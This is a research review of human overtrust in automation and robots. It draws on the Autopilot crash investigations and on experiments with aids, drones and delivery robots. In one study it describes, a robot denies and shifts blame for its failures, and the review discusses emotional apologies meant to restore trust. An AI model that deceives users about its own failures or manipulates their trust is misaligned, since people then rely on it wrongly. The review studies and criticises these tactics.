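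The other crash happened in Mountain View, California, when a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane and into a damaged highway barrier, killing the driver, Walter Huang. Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes. The car had given two visual warnings and one audible warning to put hands on the wheel, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. In the last minute, it detected his hands three times, for a total of 34 seconds. It did not detect them in the last six seconds, and he did not brake or steer away.

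The six seconds without detected hands may not mean that the driver was inattentive. The car detected hands by the force they applied to the steering wheel, so it could miss a light grip, and attentive drivers may take their hands off the wheel for that long. His failure to react and phone data showing that a game had been active during the trip are stronger signs of inattention. The NTSB concluded that he was probably distracted by the game and relied too much on Autopilot, and it also criticised how Tesla monitored drivers' attention.

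Huang's relatives told investigators that he had complained about Autopilot steering towards the same barrier on earlier trips. If that is right, he knew about the problem. He might have played down the earlier incidents because he wanted to use his commute for something else, which would be motivated belief revision. He might also have thought that a software update had fixed the fault, or planned to take over at that point and lost track of where he was. The car's data would look the same in each case. The NTSB uses "overreliance" to describe what a driver did, so the word should not be read as a finding about what he believed.

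Investigators also see only the trips that end badly. Suppose that drivers look away for long periods on 20 per cent of automated trips, and that investigators find such inattention in 80 per cent of fatal crashes. Inattention would then multiply the risk of a fatal crash by 16. That matters for safety, but investigators still would not know why drivers look away. Most trips with an inattentive driver would also end safely, giving the driver one more reason to look away again. Researchers would learn more about belief by asking a random sample of drivers, before any crash, how many of their next 1,000 trips they expect the car to complete without help, and comparing the answers with the car's record.

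## Tests of ways to counter overtrust

Someone who wants a robot to need no supervision interprets what she knows about it, decides whether to check it, and may then have to justify that decision to herself. Designers and employers can intervene at any of these steps. Most tests of remedies have measured whether people rely less on a machine, but only a few have measured whether their opinion of it changes.

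People can rely on a machine too much even when they underestimate its accuracy. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simulated flying task in which 40 students had a computerised aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. On six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it 3.9 times on average. They later estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, but the true figure was 94 per cent, so correcting their beliefs would have raised their opinion of the aid.

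### Cheaper and automatic checks

If people think well of a machine because checking it is a nuisance, making it easier to check should weaken that motive. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested easier checks on an AI that extracts facts from documents, not on a robot, but they measured both trust and reliance. They asked 162 people to judge 15 answers about articles on wildlife conservation, and deliberately made about 30 per cent of the answers wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read an explanation by a second AI, which usually defended the answer.

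| Help with checking | Seconds per correct judgement | Trust in the first AI (1–7) | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 4.1 | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 4.3 | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Explanation by a second AI | 25.4 | 5.4 | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column follows from the published rates of accuracy and acceptance if exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong.

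The paragraphs made checking more than a quarter faster without a significant loss of accuracy. If people choose convenient beliefs, as in Akerlof and Dickens's model, faster checking should also have lowered their trust in the AI, but trust hardly changed. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 0.3 points to a rise of 0.7, so trust could have fallen slightly. The experiment was also a weak test of the motive, because checking was the task itself and participants had little to lose by missing an error.

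The explanations saved the most time, but people who read them caught fewer than half of the wrong answers and trusted the first AI more. The problem was worst for answers that drew on several parts of an article, which took the most work to check. Irons and colleagues say people may have been avoiding effort. They also suggest that people who accepted more answers may have concluded that the AI was accurate, an explanation that resembles Bem's self-perception theory.

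This matters for anyone automating checks on a robot. A camera that sends the traveller a photograph of the food bowl leaves her to judge whether the cat was fed, much as the paragraphs did. If the camera's software reports only "cat fed", she could overtrust the camera too. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on AI advisers and found a similar pattern. Citing sources, which makes an answer easier to check, tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

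If a check can't be made easy, people could commit to it before they know how inconvenient it will be. The traveller might book a driver for every third day before she hears which safari outings are available. She would make nine checks in four weeks, and if the robot failed at random on one day in ten, she would have a 61 per cent chance of catching at least one failure.

The economic model predicts that a fixed schedule of checks may also lead a user to think even more highly of the robot, because believing it is perfect does her no harm if she is going to check anyway. That belief would become dangerous once the schedule ended. Participants in the cat experiment made a new decision each day, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fixed schedule would have this effect or how many people would keep to one.

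### Failures during training

People who have seen a machine fail have less freedom to believe that it never fails. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom the researchers later excluded. The students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair.

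The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it missed two of ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest. All of them then worked with it for 100 minutes, and it detected the first nine faults correctly.

When the aid missed the tenth fault, eight of the ten students who had only heard a warning (80 per cent) missed it too, compared with two of the 11 who had seen failures in training (18 per cent). When the aid missed another fault later, 22 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second missed it. The first group had learned about as much from a single failure on the job as the second had from training.

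The researchers measured the students' behaviour but not their beliefs. Students who had seen failures looked up readings about 19 times a minute while everything seemed normal, and the others did so 14 times. Ordinary learning would produce such a difference. Under the simple rule for learning from successes, someone who has seen the aid detect ten faults out of ten should put its chance of detecting the next at 92 per cent, while someone who has seen it detect only eight should put it at 75 per cent. The training gave the students information they lacked, and they had no particular reason to resist it.

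They also learned a narrow lesson. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74 per cent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. In training, they had seen it miss faults but never misdiagnose one. Bahner and colleagues report the reverse from an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, in which false diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch more closely for missed alarms. Judging each function separately is reasonable, but it means that training has to include every important kind of failure. For example, an owner who has seen her feeding robot jam may still not consider that it could serve the wrong amount.

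A fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was false. This fits the conclusion of the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts. Training can still reduce particular errors, as it did with the missed alarms.

### Warnings, displays and prompts

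General warnings are easy to add, but their effects have been weak and mixed. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students took a chatbot's diagnostic advice just as readily when a notice told them that it could make mistakes. In another, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. A robot owner might similarly accept that robots fail but make an exception for her own. More specific information seems to help more. People who read descriptions of where an AI tended to fail detected more of its errors in three kinds of task.

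Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested prompts that appeared only when someone seemed to rely too much on a machine. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and, at each checkpoint, either let the drone look for potholes or examined a picture themselves. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather but only 50 per cent once a thunderstorm began, and an on-screen indicator showed the drop. Participants had heard that people who inspected the road themselves were right about 75 per cent of the time.

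The indicator did not help much. Participants who received no prompts inspected by hand at 15 per cent of checkpoints in good weather and 22 per cent in the storm, not a significant increase. Other participants received a prompt if they chose the drone during the storm and had also chosen it at one of the previous two checkpoints. Those who read "This choice might not be a good idea" raised their rate of manual inspection from 17 to 63 per cent. The rate reached between 37 and 42 per cent among those prompted by a warning triangle, a falling tone or a cartoon drone with expressive eyes.

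People who inspected by hand in the storm were right 86 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy was 72 per cent with the written message and 60 per cent without a prompt, close to the figures of about 73 and 58 per cent expected if the prompt only changed people's choices. Differences in accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant, but people who received the written message were significantly better at distinguishing damaged roads from sound ones. The results come from 116 of the 194 participants, because the other 78 steered the drone off course and ran out of time.

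The prompts clearly changed reliance, but their effect on beliefs is less clear. Okamura and Yamada define trust as a person's estimate of the drone's success rate, but they infer it from her choices. They assume anyone who picks the drone thinks it is better at the task than she is. Someone who knows the drone does no better than chance might still pick it to save a few seconds, and the system would classify her as overtrusting.

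The researchers acknowledge this and suggest multiplying a person's own success rate by a factor, *γ*, that represents her willingness to do the work. If she would be right 86 per cent of the time and knows the drone is right 50 per cent of the time, she will still choose the drone when *γ* is below 0.58. A prompt gives her no new information about the drone, although it may embarrass her into doing the inspection.

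Such prompts also require a system that can detect when it performs worse than its user. In the experiment, the researchers knew in advance when this would happen because they controlled the weather and the drone's accuracy. A feeding robot with a faulty sensor, however, may not detect that it has failed. A permanent display of the machine's confidence avoids the need to detect overtrust, but *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) notes that continually monitoring such a display can increase people's workload.

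### Accountability, deciding first and monitoring

People have more to lose from a convenient mistake when they are held accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable. In a university thesis, Wilkins cites a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

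The results were less encouraging with professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had them fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed, and making them accountable had no significant effect. A later analysis suggested that the pilots' own sense of accountability mattered instead. The researchers did not assign that feeling at random, so it may just be more common among careful pilots. Most pilots may also already feel responsible for a flight, which would leave little for an experimenter to add.

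These experiments measured performance, so they do not show whether accountability made anyone's view of the automation more accurate. Accountability can also discourage sensible reliance, as when Almog's participants rejected good advice because they expected a review. Dissonance theory also suggests that an owner who learns she must answer for a check she has already skipped may insist more firmly that the robot was safe, because she has more to justify.

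People can also be made to think for themselves before they see a machine's answer. Buçinca and colleagues used features that interrupt quick agreement, called cognitive forcing functions, in an experiment on nutrition decisions. But Holbrook's participants often gave up their first decision when the robot disagreed. The study had no group that heard the robot first, so it is impossible to tell whether deciding beforehand made participants more independent.

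A robot owner could use the same idea to keep a later wish from swaying her estimate of the robot's reliability. Before she hears about the safari, she could write down how often she expects the robot to fail and how often she should check it. If she expects fewer failures once the outings begin, even though she has seen no more feedings, she will at least have a record of the change.

Monitoring users does not require changing their beliefs. A car can require hands on the wheel however much the driver trusts it. However, owners have found ways round such checks, and a slow monitor may even encourage overtrust. Ullrich and colleagues describe a driver who felt used to Tesla's Autopilot after a few minutes and took his hands off the wheel to see what would happen. The car did not warn him immediately. A driver who wants to look at her phone could take such a delay as a sign that she doesn't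 need to pay attention.

### Relieving or using the discomfort

If dissonance leads people to overtrust a robot, relieving their discomfort in another way might reduce the overtrust. In a self-affirmation exercise, people write about something they value, such as family or work. Someone who has just been reminded that she is a decent person may find it easier to admit that she left her cat at risk, and so have less need to persuade herself that the robot is perfect.

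The exercise could also help identify why beliefs change. If it stopped people from raising their estimate of a robot after skipping a check, this would favour dissonance over self-perception, which doesn't require discomfort. But the exercise might also make people comfortable with skipping the check. The traveller would then judge the robot accurately but still go on safari without checking.

A hypocrisy exercise uses the traveller's discomfort, instead of relieving it, to get her to check her robot. She might record a message advising other owners to check their robots, then list the days she didn't check hers. The easiest way to be consistent would be to start checking. But she could also decide that her robot is too reliable for the advice to apply, which would make her overtrust worse. Giving her an easy way to check the robot immediately after the exercise might reduce that risk.

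Neither the cat experiment nor the staged encounters with robots used these methods. The methods also depend on a theory with mixed support, since the replication by Vaidis and colleagues did not confirm its prediction about free choice.

### Programmed failures and visible flaws

Ullrich and colleagues suggest that designers could prevent an unbroken run of good experiences by programming harmless failures. Their example is a coffee machine that pours too much water about every third time, so its owner learns to watch it. They consider this questionable because it causes users needless trouble and harms the manufacturer's reputation. They think small signs of imperfection, such as faulty grammar in a robot's speech, would be more realistic, but they tested neither idea.

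Bahner's results cast doubt on whether people would learn the right lesson from such failures. Students who had seen an aid miss alarms did not become more careful about its diagnoses, even though the same device produced both the alarms and the diagnoses. An owner who hears her feeding robot make a grammatical mistake has even less reason to expect its motor to jam.

An owner who generalises from harmless faults may become too cautious. Suppose a robot waters seedlings worth 50 euros and fails to do so on one day in 100, and its maker adds a harmless fault on another ten days in 100. An owner who can't tell the two apart would expect to lose 5.50 euros a day by not checking, when the true figure is 50 cents, so she would pay 2 euros for a check that isn't worth making. Excessive distrust can also lead people to give up a useful machine. Skitka's students responded correctly to 89 of 100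 events with an imperfect aid, compared with 84 for students who had no aid.

Visible flaws might even increase trust. Ullrich and colleagues quote a smartphone user who said that little quirks make a device "more likable, more humane". This complicates their proposal, because people may judge a likeable robot too generously, as Manor's students seem to have done with the attentive robot dog.

Secret failures are also deceptive, and owners may find out about them. An owner who wants to believe in her robot can then dismiss a real fault as one of the harmless, deliberate ones. Announced exercises avoid much of this problem. A manufacturer could tell buyers that the robot will simulate a jam several times in the first month, and afterwards show them which jams were fake. Owners would practise noticing the kind of failure that matters, and could agree to the exercise in advance.

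### Apologies and denials

Much research on trust after a robot's mistake is about how to restore that trust. This is useful if people have become too suspicious. But if they already trusted the robot too much before the mistake, and it has not improved since, restoring their trust leads them to overtrust it again.

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, gave participants a simulated hospital job. In each of 60 rounds, participants either let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steered it by remote control. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time when it worked by itself. After a failure, it gave a short or long explanation, apologised and promised to improve, or denied that it had made a mistake. One denial was "I didn't make a mistake. No one was there to get the delivery."

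The researchers fitted a statistical model to the choices of 16 participants. In the model, a person's trust is either high or low, and each event has some chance of changing it.

| Robot's message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

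If these estimates are right, a person with high trust who saw three failures in a row would have a 68 per cent chance of still trusting the robot after three denials, and a 30 per cent chance after three apologies. Esterwood and Robert had expected denials to make matters worse. Every failure came with a message, so the experiment cannot show whether a denial preserves more trust than saying nothing. The ranking of the messages is also uncertain because there were only 16 participants.

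Preserved trust could be harmful here because of the scoring rule. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand earned 30. Sending the robot by itself earned 12.5 points on average, and it would have had to succeed about 87 per cent of the time to be the better choice. By the model's estimates, people with high trust sent it by itself on every simple delivery and on 91 per cent of the complicated ones, while people with low trust did so about half of the time. Some may have been willing to lose points to avoid the work, but anyone who wanted the highest score trusted the robot too much.

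When a robot denies fault by blaming the room information or an absent patient, it gives someone who dislikes steering a reason to ignore the failure. If the denial is true, the failure is little evidence of how reliable the robot is, and that person is right to keep trusting it. In the experiment, the robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time whatever it had said, so its messages did not help predict whether the next delivery would succeed. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people or shift blame from a robot that is at fault.

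An apology can also raise people's opinion of a robot without any new evidence that it works. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 students work with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks and counted stock. They measured trust with a 14-item version of the scale that Ullrich's group used, here scored from 0 to 100. In the delivery task, average trust was 76.5 after a success and 57.0 after a failure. The robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44 per cent of the loss. In the counting task, trust recovered 38 per cent of the loss.

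Trust recovered mostly in ratings of how friendly and communicative the robot seemed. Ratings of its competence and consistency also rose, from the low 50s to the low 60s in the delivery task, although it had done nothing except apologise. Participants may have taken the apology as a sign that the robot had recognised its mistake. But everyone received the apology, so trust might have recovered partly because participants had time to calm down or were answering the same questions again.

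Aroyo and colleagues call it a form of deception to design a robot to seem empathetic in order to get a certain response. A sad face after a failure comes close to this if it is meant to make people use the robot again. The robot could instead give an honest message about what went wrong, whether anyone has fixed the fault, and how often it is likely to recur.

Trust dampening, which de Visser and colleagues discussed in 2020, means deliberately lowering trust that is too high. Naderi and colleagues give confidence scores and openness about a robot's limits as examples. After a failed delivery, a robot could report that it fails on one trip in four and recommend steering it by hand. This message would not win back much goodwill, but in Mangalindan's task it would have directed people to the option that earned more. A manufacturer could lower trust too far by exaggerating the risk to protect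 itself from liability, so the failure rate has to come from the robot's actual record.

### Information may not be enough

A warning, a reliability display or a demonstration can help someone who doesn't know how often a robot fails. Someone who wants to avoid checking the robot's work may already know, or may find a reason to disregard what she learns. Designers should therefore ask users how reliable they think the robot is before giving them more information. If users' estimates are accurate and they still don't check, the designer should make the check shorter or increase the penalty for skipping it. If their estimates are too high even though they have seen the robot's record, showing it to them again may not change much.

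Several experiments are consistent with this advice but don't prove it. Skitka's students followed a machine that they underestimated, and Okamura and Yamada's participants kept using a failing drone even though the screen showed its reliability. Okamura and Yamada suggest that people may not have understood what the indicator meant for their task, an explanation that doesn't involve wishful thinking. The best evidence that wishful thinking can persist despite a remedy comes from Engelmann's pattern experiments, where larger rewards for accuracy mostly failed to reduce it, but those participants were not judging a machine.

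None of these tests both tried a remedy and randomly assigned people a reason to want the robot to be reliable. The proposed experiment with the feeding robot could do both if half of the people with each kind of check also saw an exact count of the robot's failures. If the count corrected overestimates equally well with both kinds of check, information would be enough to counter the wish. If people facing the tedious check remained more optimistic after seeing the count, designers would have good reason to make the check less tedious.
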